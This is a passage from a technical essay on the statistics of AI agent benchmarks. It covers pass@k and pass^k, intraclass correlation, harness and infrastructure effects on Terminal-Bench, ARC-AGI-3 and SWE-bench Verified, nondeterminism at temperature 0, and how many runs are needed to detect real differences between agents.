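DeepSeek's model solved slightly more tasks in at least one of three attempts (pass@3) but far fewer in all three (pass^3). With 108 tasks, the pass@3 gap could easily be due to chance, while the pass^3 gap is just large enough to distinguish from chance.

### When a cheap model can be retried

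A seller might argue that consistency matters little for a cheap model because the buyer can rerun it after a failure. At a tenth of the price, ten attempts cost no more than one with the expensive model.

The argument holds if there is a way to distinguish good attempts from bad ones before their results take effect. Yao and colleagues associate pass@k with programming because tests can reject faulty code. With a perfect check, the second agent in the table of invented results would reach a 99% success rate within four attempts, averaging only about 1.4 attempts per task.

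In customer service, this is much harder. The benchmark checks each attempt against a known correct end state, which a real shop doesn't have. A failed attempt may also do damage that a retry can't repair. In τ-bench, for example, the shop's policy allows only one return per order, so an agent that returns the wrong item can't then return the right one.

An imperfect check limits what retries can achieve. Suppose a check accepts every good attempt and wrongly accepts 30% of bad ones. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time, out of 100 attempts the check accepts 70 good ones and 9 bad ones and rejects the other 21. However many times the agent retries, only 70/79, or 89%, of the accepted results will be correct. On a harder task with a 20% success rate, that figure falls to 45%.

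In *Bank-World* (2026), agents attempted 25 banking tasks eight times each. In one of the benchmark's two settings, agents using Grok and OpenAI's Sol each solved 20 tasks at least once, so both have a pass@8 of 80%. But Sol solved eight tasks on all eight attempts, while Grok solved only one that consistently. On these results, a buyer who can run eight attempts and always recognize a correct answer could treat the two as equals, but one who has to rely on the first answer should prefer Sol.

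Neither agent solved the remaining five tasks in any of its eight attempts. Retrying is a poor way to handle tasks that a model cannot do, even if more attempts might eventually produce a success.

### Variation between tasks and within them

How much retries can help depends on where the variation in an agent's results comes from. Let *p*ᵢ be the agent's chance of success on task *i*, and *p* the average of these chances. The variance of a single outcome then splits into two parts:

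*p*(1 − *p*) = variance of *p*ᵢ across tasks + average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

The first part comes from some tasks being harder for the agent than others, and the second comes from the agent's inconsistency within each task. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the first part divided by the total variance. It is 1 for the invented agent that always solves the same 70% of tasks and 0 for the one that solves each task 70% of the time, although both have a total variance of 0.21.

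The ICC and the success rate together determine how often an agent succeeds twice in a row:

pass^2 = *p*² + ICC × *p*(1 − *p*)

This gives 70% for the first invented agent and 49% for the second.

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) applied the ICC to agents that search the web. They used all 165 validation questions from GAIA, which tests general assistants at three levels of difficulty, and 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. Most models attempted each question 64 times. The table shows results for GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search. The within-task figures are calculated from the published between-task variance and ICC.

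| Questions | Model | Success rate | Between tasks | Within tasks | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.30 |
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.094 | 0.63 |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.174 | 0.063 | 0.74 |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.50 |

Comparing success rates and pass^k directly is safer than relying on ICC. Mustahsan and colleagues read a higher ICC as a sign of a more consistent agent and advise trusting an accuracy gain only if the ICC rises too, but their own results show why this is bad advice. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o has a lower ICC than GPT-5 but less than half its within-task variance. GPT-4o is quite consistent there because it nearly always fails, and its ICC is low mainly because the questions hardly differ in difficulty for it. On FRAMES, GPT-5 has the lower ICC, yet the formula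 for pass^2 gives it a 69% chance of succeeding twice in a row, compared with 58% for GPT-4o. A buyer who followed the rule would reject GPT-5 on FRAMES even though it has both the higher success rate and the higher pass^2.

The ICC is more useful for planning a test. If an agent makes *m* attempts at each of *n* tasks, the variance of its average score is

between-task variance / *n* + within-task variance / (*n* × *m*)

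Extra attempts at the same tasks do not change the task-sampling error. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance and the budget is 400 attempts. Four attempts at each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% smaller than 40 attempts at each of 10 tasks.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found a median ICC of 0.74 when models attempted 99 programming problems five times each. At that value, even repeating the runs indefinitely would narrow a confidence interval by only 14% compared with a single run.

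A common mistake is to count every attempt as a new task. Mustahsan and colleagues print a formula that makes this mistake by dividing by the total number of attempts. For GPT-5 on the 26 hardest GAIA questions, the formula would give an interval of about ±2.4 points. Their results table gives ±16 points, which is the right order of magnitude for 26 questions.

### More variation than coin flips would give

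In these formulas, repeated attempts at a task are independent, and each succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, tested how well this model describes results on Toolathlon and AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. They began with a Rasch model, which gives each agent one ability score and each task one difficulty score. The agent's chance of success increases with its ability score minus the task's difficulty score.

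If the attempts were independent coin flips with the model's probability *p*, the number of successes in *m* attempts would have a variance of *mp*(1 − *p*). Buran and Čadek compared this with a beta-binomial model, which lets the probability itself vary around the predicted value. In its standard form, it multiplies the variance by

1 + (*m* − 1) / (*κ* + 1)

where a smaller *κ* means more extra variation, or *overdispersion*. With three attempts and a *κ* of 3, for example, the variance is 1.5 times as large. The beta-binomial model fitted both benchmarks much better. It barely changed the ranking of agents, with a correlation of at least 0.995 between the orders, but it showed that standard methods substantially understate the uncertainty.

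Overdispersion here means that an agent's attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together more often than the coin-flip model predicts. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) analyses public Toolathlon records in which 22 models each attempted the 108 tasks three times. Only 515 of the 2,376 model-task combinations (22%) had a mix of successes and failures.

One plausible reason is that a single ability score doesn't show when a model is good at some tasks and bad at others, such as good with spreadsheets but bad with calendars. Another is that something outside the model, such as a faulty tool, affects all the attempts. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems find known security flaws, also fitted both kinds of statistical model to its results, and the beta-binomial version again predicted them much better.

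For someone comparing a fast model with a reference model, this means that repeated attempts add less information than their number suggests.

### GLM-5.3-Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 on Toolathlon

Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash on 26 August 2026 as a cheaper model for coding and agent work. *Z.ai releases GLM-5.3-Flash* (van Weelie, 2026) reports the company's figures for Toolathlon Verified, a later version of Toolathlon, on which GLM-5.3-Flash scores 78.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 76.2%. The reseller APIYI, in a September 2026 notice, lists GLM-5.3-Flash at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, about a ninth of the price of the larger GLM-5.3.

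Z.ai's test seems to have been fairer than many company comparisons. Its model card for the larger model, *GLM-5.3*, lists the same 76.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. According to that card, all the Toolathlon Verified results are averages of three runs on the benchmark's official evaluation service. If Z.ai tested the Flash model the same way, Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 faced the same tasks and conditions.

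To find the error in the difference, we need the number of tasks and the ICC. Suppose that Toolathlon Verified still has 108 tasks. The March leaderboard gives a rough ICC, because with three attempts the share of tasks with mixed results, pass@3 − pass^3, is three times the within-task variance. For MiniMax-M2.1, the within-task variance comes to 0.080 out of a total of 0.241, so the ICC is about two thirds. If that also holds for GLM-5.3-Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, the standard error of the difference is

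√( (0.784 × 0.216 + 0.762 × 0.238) / 108 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3) ) = 5.0 points

The Flash model's lead of 2.2 points then has a 95% interval from about −8 to +12 points. This shows a match at a margin of 10 points but not at 5, and it doesn't show that the Flash model is better. The benchmark can detect a much weaker model. Z.ai's older GLM-5.2 scored 59.9%, 16 points below Claude Opus 4.8, with an interval of about 11 points either way.

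Comparing the two models task by task might show whether they match at the tighter margin, without any new runs. If their chances of success had a correlation above about 0.55 across the 108 tasks, the lower end of the interval would rise above −5, which would establish a match.

The averages also don't show how consistently the Flash model repeats its successes. On one group of 48 tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, the model succeeded at least once in three attempts on 26 tasks but all three times on only 15. A buyer who cannot check each result would need the same figures for Claude Opus 4.8 before switching.

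## Terminal-Bench 2: how the harness and the number of tasks limit a ranking

Z.ai appears to have tested GLM-5.3-Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 on the same evaluation service, under the same conditions. On Terminal-Bench, the best-known test of agents that work by typing commands, people can submit almost any combination of model and harness, so the leaderboard ranks harnesses as well as models. The ranking is based on only 89 tasks.

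### Eighty-nine tasks, five attempts each

The Terminal-Bench team, at Stanford University and the Laude Institute, released version 2.0 in November 2025. The tasks include compiling code, training a model and configuring a server. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) explains that each task consists of a written instruction, a container (an isolated environment with its own files and programs), a set of tests and a reference solution. The tests check the state of the container after the agent stops. The team also supplies Terminus 2, a harness that works with any company's model.

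Agents attempt every task at least five times, and the leaderboard shows the average success rate with a confidence interval. In Snorkel AI's copy of the version 2.0 leaderboard, the top ten entries range from 77.3% to 84.7%. Three of these entries use GPT-5.5, each in a different harness, and another three combine several models.

The printed intervals, about 2 to 3 points either way, look too narrow. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own harness, Codex CLI, has 82.2% ± 2.2. Five attempts at 89 tasks make 445 attempts. If the intraclass correlation (the share of variation that comes from differences between tasks) is 0.6, the interval depends on what it covers:

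| What the interval covers | Points either way |
|---|---|
| Run-to-run variation only | 2.2 |
| Both kinds of error, wrongly treating all 445 attempts as independent | 3.6 |
| Both kinds of error, with 89 tasks and five attempts at each | 6.6 |

The leaderboard's figure agrees with the first row. It probably measures how much the score would change if the agent repeated these 89 tasks, and leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

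A reanalysis of the benchmark's public records in August 2026 allowed for that uncertainty. It covered 52,104 attempts and compared all 325 possible pairs of 26 agents. The intraclass correlations were between 0.5 and 0.8. Treating the attempts as independent made the intervals half as wide as they should be, a difference similar to that between the second and third rows of the table.

The reanalysis could not distinguish 24 of the 25 pairs of neighbours in the ranking, which is expected because neighbours have similar scores. The agents ranked 5th to 13th all scored between 62% and 67%, so an agent could move several places by luck. The benchmark is much better at detecting large differences, and the reanalysis could distinguish 77% of all pairs.

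### The bootstrap over tasks

The reanalysis calculated its intervals with a *bootstrap*, which estimates how much a result would change with new data by repeatedly drawing samples from the existing data. To compare agents A and B, an analyst can proceed as follows:

1. For each task, calculate the share of attempts on which each agent succeeded, and subtract B's share from A's. If A passed four times out of five and B twice, the difference is +0.4.
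2. Draw 89 tasks at random from the 89, returning each to the pool before the next draw. Some tasks will come up two or three times, and about 37% won't come up at all.
3. Average the differences over the tasks drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Sort the resulting averages and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span the 95% confidence interval.

The analyst has to draw whole tasks, with all their attempts, because five attempts at one task provide much less information than single attempts at five tasks. Drawing individual attempts would repeat the mistake in the table's second row. Step 1 also gives each task equal weight, which matters because some tasks had many more attempts than others.

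More repetitions make the calculation more precise but add no information about the agents. For two agents that succeed about 80% of the time, with an intraclass correlation of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.5 between their results across tasks, the interval for the difference is about ±6.9 points. Two such agents could score identically and still fail the non-inferiority rule with a 5-point margin. Unlimited attempts at the same tasks would narrow the interval only to about ±6.0 points, while about 170 tasks with five attempts each would narrow it to ±5.

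### Correcting for many comparisons

If all 26 agents were equally good, and an analyst tested each of the 325 pairs at the usual 5% level, about 16 pairs would by chance appear to differ. The reanalysis corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of reported differences that are false.

The analyst sorts the 325 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *i*-th one with

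0.05 × *i* / 325

The smallest p-value has to be at most 0.00015, while the limit for the 250th is 0.038. The analyst finds the largest p-value within its limit and counts that pair, and every pair with a smaller p-value, as different. The reanalysis found about 250 differences this way, of which no more than about 12 should be false on average. Holm's method is stricter and limits the chance of even one false finding.

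The reanalysis describes the other 23% of pairs, about 75, as "statistically equivalent". Its test does not show this, because a difference that is not significant can still be larger than a user would accept. The correction adds to the problem because it requires stronger evidence of a difference, so with a stricter correction even more pairs would count as "equivalent" without any new data.

Claims of a match also need a correction, to limit false matches. Suppose a company tests a fast model against six frontier models, each better than it by the full margin. Each test has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing a match, so the chance of at least one false match can be almost 15%. The company can avoid this by naming a single reference model before testing.

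### One model in several harnesses

The reanalysis also compared the scores of the same model in different harnesses:

| Model | Number of harnesses | Highest minus lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 15 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 8 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 3 | 6 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 4 points |

The two smallest ranges could easily be due to chance, but the 22-point range for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small, fast model, is hard to explain that way. According to the reanalysis, choosing a harness matters more than choosing between the top models. That comparison is uneven because it sets the largest gap among several harnesses against the gap between adjacent models in a ranking, which is always small.

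Even so, harness effects of this size make it impossible to compare two models if each runs in a different kind of harness. On Terminal-Bench's official board for version 2.1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 each appear both in their maker's harness and in Terminus 2. The table gives GPT-5.5's score minus Claude Fable 5's for each combination:

| | Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code (83.1%) | Claude Fable 5 in Terminus 2 (80.4%) |
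|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI (83.4%) | +0.3 | +3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 in Terminus 2 (78.2%) | −4.9 | −2.2 |

None of these gaps is large enough to rule out chance. But a company could present GPT-5.5 as 3 points ahead or almost 5 points behind without changing either model. GPT-5.5 trails by 2.2 points in Terminus 2, and moving it to Codex CLI adds 5.2 points, which produces the 3-point lead. If a company runs its fast model in its own harness and the reference model in a generic one, the fast model's score includes a similar gain from the harness, and the reader can't tell how large it is.

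A model does not always score higher in its maker's own harness. Snorkel AI lists Gemini 3 Pro at 73.9% in Terminus 2 and 65.8% in Google's Gemini CLI. Epoch AI notes that some harnesses set or adjust the reasoning effort themselves, which may also explain some of the difference between harnesses.

### How large harness effects are in controlled tests

Leaderboard entries come from different teams, who may have put very different amounts of work into their harnesses. Controlled experiments mostly find smaller harness effects. *HarnessTax* (2026), by researchers at UC Berkeley and the evaluation company Arena, ran seven models in three coding harnesses. Success rates barely changed between harnesses, although the cost of achieving similar quality differed by up to five times. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared three harnesses on 50 tasks from a related benchmark, Terminal-Bench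 Pro. A given model's scores differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was distinguishable from zero.

In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) used 80 private coding tasks to test whether models do better in their makers' harnesses. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in Anthropic's harness than in a neutral one, with an interval from −10.0 to +7.5. GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in OpenAI's, with an interval from −4.4 to +6.9. The GPT-5.5 interval rules out a loss of more than 5 points from using OpenAI's harness, but not a gain of almost 7.

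These comparisons don't measure how much results vary when the same agent is rerun in the same harness. Liu and Han (2026) measured this in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, which tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent, mainly on SWE-bench Verified. Among its 45 hardest tasks, a typical rerun changed the outcome of 13%. Switching the harness also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%.

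Liu and Han also ran a proper equivalence test on 445 other tasks. They checked whether the 90% interval for each difference between harnesses lay within 5 points of zero, a slightly looser standard than using a 95% interval. Eight of twelve comparisons met it.

The exceptions matter when judging a fast model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the larger set. One likely reason is that OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue when a response reaches its length limit. This ended 34 attempts, and all but one failed. Claude Code reached its own limit in 52 attempts and prompted the model to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, however, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, so a harness's effect on one model is a poor guide to its effect on another.

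GLM-5.3-Flash lost even more in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which tests agents on 58 chains of coding requests. It completed 32 of the chains in mini-SWE-agent, and its completion rate was 29.3 percentage points lower in Codex CLI. It also broke existing features far more often in every other harness than in mini-SWE-agent. For seven of the twelve harness changes in that test, the interval for the effect included zero.

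An incompatibility as small as a pair of brackets can cause such a loss. In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran models on 55 OSWorld tasks and changed only the format of the models' commands. Kimi K3's average score fell from 87.7 to 32.7 out of 100, while Qwen3.8 Flash Next's rose from 28.9 to 81.6, reversing their order. In one failure, Qwen3.8 Flash Next gave click coordinates as [780] and [126], but the harness accepted only plain numbers. After three invalid replies, the task ended with a score of zero before the agent had clicked on anything.

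Fast models may be more exposed to these problems than frontier models, but the evidence is mixed. Across 126 harness configurations, the middle 80% of GPT-6 Astra's average scores lay between 84 and 94, compared with 50 to 87 for Qwen3.8 Flash Next. But Claude Fable 5 varied almost as much as the Qwen model, with a range of 52 to 88. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), which ran ten models in seven harnesses, weaker models varied more between harnesses when a score of 0.8 on a task counted as success, but not when only full credit did.

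### One common harness or each model's best

An evaluator can run both models in one common harness, or each in the harness that suits it best. The choice made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules the agent has to work out for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% in the organisation's Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the harness compresses long conversations.

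The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap is large at every level:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

In the first harness, Astra scores 45 points lower with little reasoning than with a lot. In the second, the gap is 0.6 points, but both scores are so close to the maximum that we can't infer much from them about harder work.

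With a common harness, the evaluator changes only the model, so a difference in score is easier to attribute to the model. Outsiders can also run a common harness without help from any vendor. Vals AI, an independent tester, lists models run in Terminus 2, with their costs and times. But a common harness isn't necessarily neutral, as Qwen3.8 Flash Next's brackets show. It tests every model under one set of conventions, which may resemble those that one of the models was trained on.

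The argument for using the best harness is that customers don't deliberately cripple the models they run. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes this case for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no frontier model got past the first level in the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and compress the conversation. ARC Prize accepts that both questions are worth asking and now reports both scores, clearly labelled.

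Comparing models by their scores in their best harnesses favors the more variable model, because the highest of many single-run scores is partly luck, and luck helps that model more. In Zhao and colleagues' study, which ran each of 126 configurations once, Qwen3.8 Flash Next scored 92.4 in its best configuration and GPT-6 Astra scored 94.4. That gap of 2 points grew to 15 when scores were averaged over all the configurations. *Harness-Bench* avoids this bias by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and measuring the gain on another. It also keeps tasks with the same grading template in the same set.

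Testing both models in the same harness suits a developer who is swapping models, while testing each in its best harness suits a buyer of a finished agent, provided that both models got a similar amount of tuning. Either comparison should state the harnesses used, as *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues. In one of its examples, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding suite, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

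### Repaired tasks, machine resources and time limits

In May 2026, the Terminal-Bench team released version 2.1, which repairs 28 of the 89 tasks. Nine depended on outside software or websites that had since changed. Eight allowed too little time, memory or other resources for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. Others had instructions that contradicted their tests. In one, the instructions specified a query for the database system PostgreSQL, but the tests checked for the output of a different system, Spark SQL.

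Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most from the repairs, about 12 points. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found in *Benchmarks as Software* that the order of 19 agents stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958. That correlation still corresponds to a typical move of one or two places, which is enough to swap a fast model with its reference model if they were ranked next to each other.

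The computer that runs the test also affects the score. If a container has too little memory, a program can stop halfway through, and the agent then fails a task it might have solved. In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, Anthropic reports a 6-percentage-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the least and the most resources. ZenML's summary of the same work, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), reports that extra resources mostly prevented accidental failures up to three times the specified amount. Beyond that, they let agents solve tasks they couldn't solve before. If a company tested its fast model on machines with extra resources and copied the reference model's score from elsewhere, the gain from the hardware could exceed a 5-point margin.

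A time limit can favour a fast model even on identical machines. Suppose that, with unlimited time, the reference model would solve 80 of 100 tasks and the fast model 72. If the reference model runs out of time on ten of its 80 and the fast model on none of its 72, the reference model scores 70% and appears to be 2 points behind instead of 8 ahead. That ranking is right for a customer who would stop waiting at the same point, but a customer who runs jobs overnight would get better results from the reference model.

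The effect of the time limit varies between experiments. In Arjmandi's experiments, the limit stopped 81 attempts, but 22 of those had already produced code that passed the tests, so counting every timeout as a failure would miss those successes. When Liu and Han gave OpenCode a longer limit on the 45 hard tasks, it no longer timed out, but the number of tasks it passed changed by only one.

The latest version, Terminal-Bench 4.0, allows eight hours for every task, and frontier models now rarely run out of time. Anthropic's mid-tier Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes does. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for the larger Claude Opus 5, so a smaller model doesn't always benefit from a tight limit. The new version reduces the noise from timeouts, but it has only 66 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. Under the same assumptions as before,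 this would widen the interval for a difference between two agents from about ±6.9 to ±8.0 points.

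## SWE-bench Verified, run ten times over

Terminal-Bench has so few tasks that its intervals stay wide no matter how many times an agent repeats them. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks and was for some time the most widely used test for coding agents. In February 2026, researchers at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology published ten complete runs of every agent they tested on it. That same month, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

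### A benchmark in retirement

Each task comes from a problem that was reported and later fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The agent receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to repair the code. The repaired code must then pass two sets of tests that the agent never sees. The first set fails on the old code and checks that the problem is fixed. The second passes on the old code and checks that the agent hasn't broken anything else. OpenAI selected the 500 tasks in 2024 from 1,699 original SWE-bench tasks, each reviewed by three software engineers.

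OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for dropping the benchmark. The first is that some tasks are faulty. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Often the tests require a detail that the task description never mentions, such as a specific function name. An agent that fails all 82 can score at most 83.6%. The second reason is that models have seen the answers in training. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each reproduced the human fix for at least one task, or details of it.

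Others have drawn the same conclusion. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which also gives an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks are faulty. Vals AI has archived its own page, and the coding index in Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* uses three other suites. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail, including leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

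These faults can make a comparison between two models misleading, because a fast model that remembers more of the answers may seem to match a better one. They do much less harm to a study of how one agent's score varies, since all ten runs face the same faults. If anything, such a study will slightly understate how much scores would vary on a sound benchmark, because an agent tends to get the same result on each run of a task that is impossible or memorised. The grading also adds little noise, as it doesn't rely on a live website or a judging model.

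### Sixty thousand attempts

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models that anyone can download. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it with extra training in coding, and Devstral-2 is a 123-billion-parameter coding model from Mistral. Each model ran in two harnesses, nano-agent, a minimal program the researchers wrote, and R2E-Gym, in which DeepSWE-preview had been trained. In each harness, the models ran at their recommended *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of words is, and at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most likely continuation. This made 12 configurations, each run ten times on 500 tasks.

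In the table, "SD" is the standard deviation of the ten scores and "spread" is the highest score minus the lowest, both in percentage points.

| Model and temperature | nano-agent: average | SD | Spread | R2E-Gym: average | SD | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 0.6 | 16.4% | 0.7 | 2.2 | 23.9% | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, 0 | 16.4% | 1.2 | 3.6 | 22.3% | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| DeepSWE-preview, 1.0 | 31.4% | 1.0 | 3.6 | 34.4% | 1.5 | 5.4 |
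| DeepSWE-preview, 0 | 20.4% | 1.0 | 3.2 | 19.2% | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Devstral-2, 0.2 | 63.5% | 1.1 | 3.2 | 34.9% | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Devstral-2, 0 | 63.8% | 1.6 | 6.0 | 35.4% | 1.7 | 5.8 |

The spread is the gap between the best and worst of ten runs, so it exaggerates the usual difference between two runs. But with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, roughly the median, two single runs of the same agent would still differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time. Companies have announced improvements of that size based on a single run. Bjarnason and colleagues also cite another team's experiments on the same benchmark, which had a median standard deviation of 1.2 points.

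The table also shows that the choice of harness can change the result. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview averages half a point less than Devstral-2, a model almost four times its size. If the two models' results are even slightly correlated from task to task, DeepSWE-preview would pass the non-inferiority rule with a 5-point margin. In nano-agent, it is 32 points behind. R2E-Gym could have put Devstral-2 at a disadvantage because DeepSWE-preview had trained in that harness, and because R2E-Gym stopped each attempt after 100 tool calls, while nano-agent allowed 500. Repeating the runs doesn't reduce this kind of error, because it is the same in all ten.

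### Why temperature 0 still gives different answers

At temperature 0, a language model always picks the most likely next *token* (a word or part of a word), so it should write the same text whenever it gets the same input. But in all six comparisons in the ten-run study, scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at the recommended setting. The increases are small enough to be chance, but the pooled results rule out temperature 0 reducing the variation by more than about a tenth.

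Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model performs an enormous number of additions for each token, and a different order can slightly change the probabilities it assigns to the next token.

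The order of the additions changes because a server processes several users' requests together, in a *batch*, and divides up the additions differently for batches of different sizes. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, so a user who sends the same request twice can't control it. Engineers often blame chips that run many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that this is mostly wrong, since the same multiplication on the same chip gives an identical result a thousand times in a row.

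Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, they diverged: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers made the order of additions independent of the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test, this fix increased the time to process a set of requests from 26 to 42 seconds.

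The difference is trivial in an answer about Feynman, but an agent reads everything it has written so far before each step, so one changed word can send the rest of the attempt in another direction. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two attempts at the same task usually diverged within the first 1% of their length. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first difference was the 5th token at the recommended temperature and the 56th at temperature 0, so even at temperature 0 nearly the whole attempt could be affected.

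One of their examples concerns a change to Django, a web framework. Two attempts by Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "search for the Paginator class" and the other with "check the Django source code". The first searched a single file, whose location it had guessed correctly, but put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, then studied the code more carefully, and passed.

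A perfectly repeatable agent would not give a more trustworthy score, because it would only repeat one of its many possible results, and a slightly different wording of the task could produce another. Temperature 0 can also change what the test measures. It lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other, so an evaluator who chose it to reduce noise would have badly underrated the model.

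### Five attempts at each task

An agent's score can stay similar from run to run even when the tasks it solves change considerably. The study reports this variation with pass@5, the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in five attempts, and pass^5, the share it solves in all five.

| Agent | Success rate | pass@5 | pass^5 | Sometimes solved, sometimes not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 37.4% |
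| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 27.1% |

The last column is pass@5 minus pass^5. The share of tasks that DeepSWE-preview solves reliably is less than half its success rate. Bjarnason and colleagues take the narrower gap for Devstral-2 as a sign that stronger models are more consistent. Their other results make this doubtful, because Devstral-2 also gains the most from retrying, 24.9 points from one attempt to five, in R2E-Gym at temperature 0. Consistency apparently depends on the combination of model and harness.

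Results for individual tasks also give a better estimate of run-to-run variation than the overall scores do. If an agent solves a task with probability *p*, its chance of at least one success in two attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)². Subtracting *p* leaves *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a single attempt. Averaged over tasks, this means that

within-task variance = pass@2 − pass@1

*SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced an early coding harness, shows why this is useful. Its developers ran the harness six times with GPT-4 on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the original benchmark. The six scores had a standard deviation of 0.49 points, which the developers judged relatively low. But pass@1 was 17.94% and pass@2 was 23.89%, so the within-task variance was about 0.06 and the expected standard deviation between runs was √(0.06/300), or 1.4 points. The six scores were probably this close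 by luck. In Wang's simulated example with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from overall scores has about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions.

### Planning the number of runs

The number of runs needed to detect a real difference between two agents depends partly on how much scores vary from run to run. If each agent makes *n* runs and single-run scores have a standard deviation of *s*, each agent's average has a standard error of *s*/√*n*, and the difference between the two averages has a standard error of *s*√(2/*n*).

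A difference counts as significant at the usual 5% level when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference *d* were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured one would fall short half the time. For an 80% chance of success, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors out:

*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × *s*√(2/*n*)

Solving for *n* gives the rule in the study:

runs per agent = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²

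With *s* = 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference requires 9 runs, and detecting a 1-point difference requires 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. The number also depends on *s*. For a 2-point difference, the least variable configuration in the study would need 2 runs and the most variable would need 13. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of detecting a 2-point difference needs 15 runs at the median *s*.

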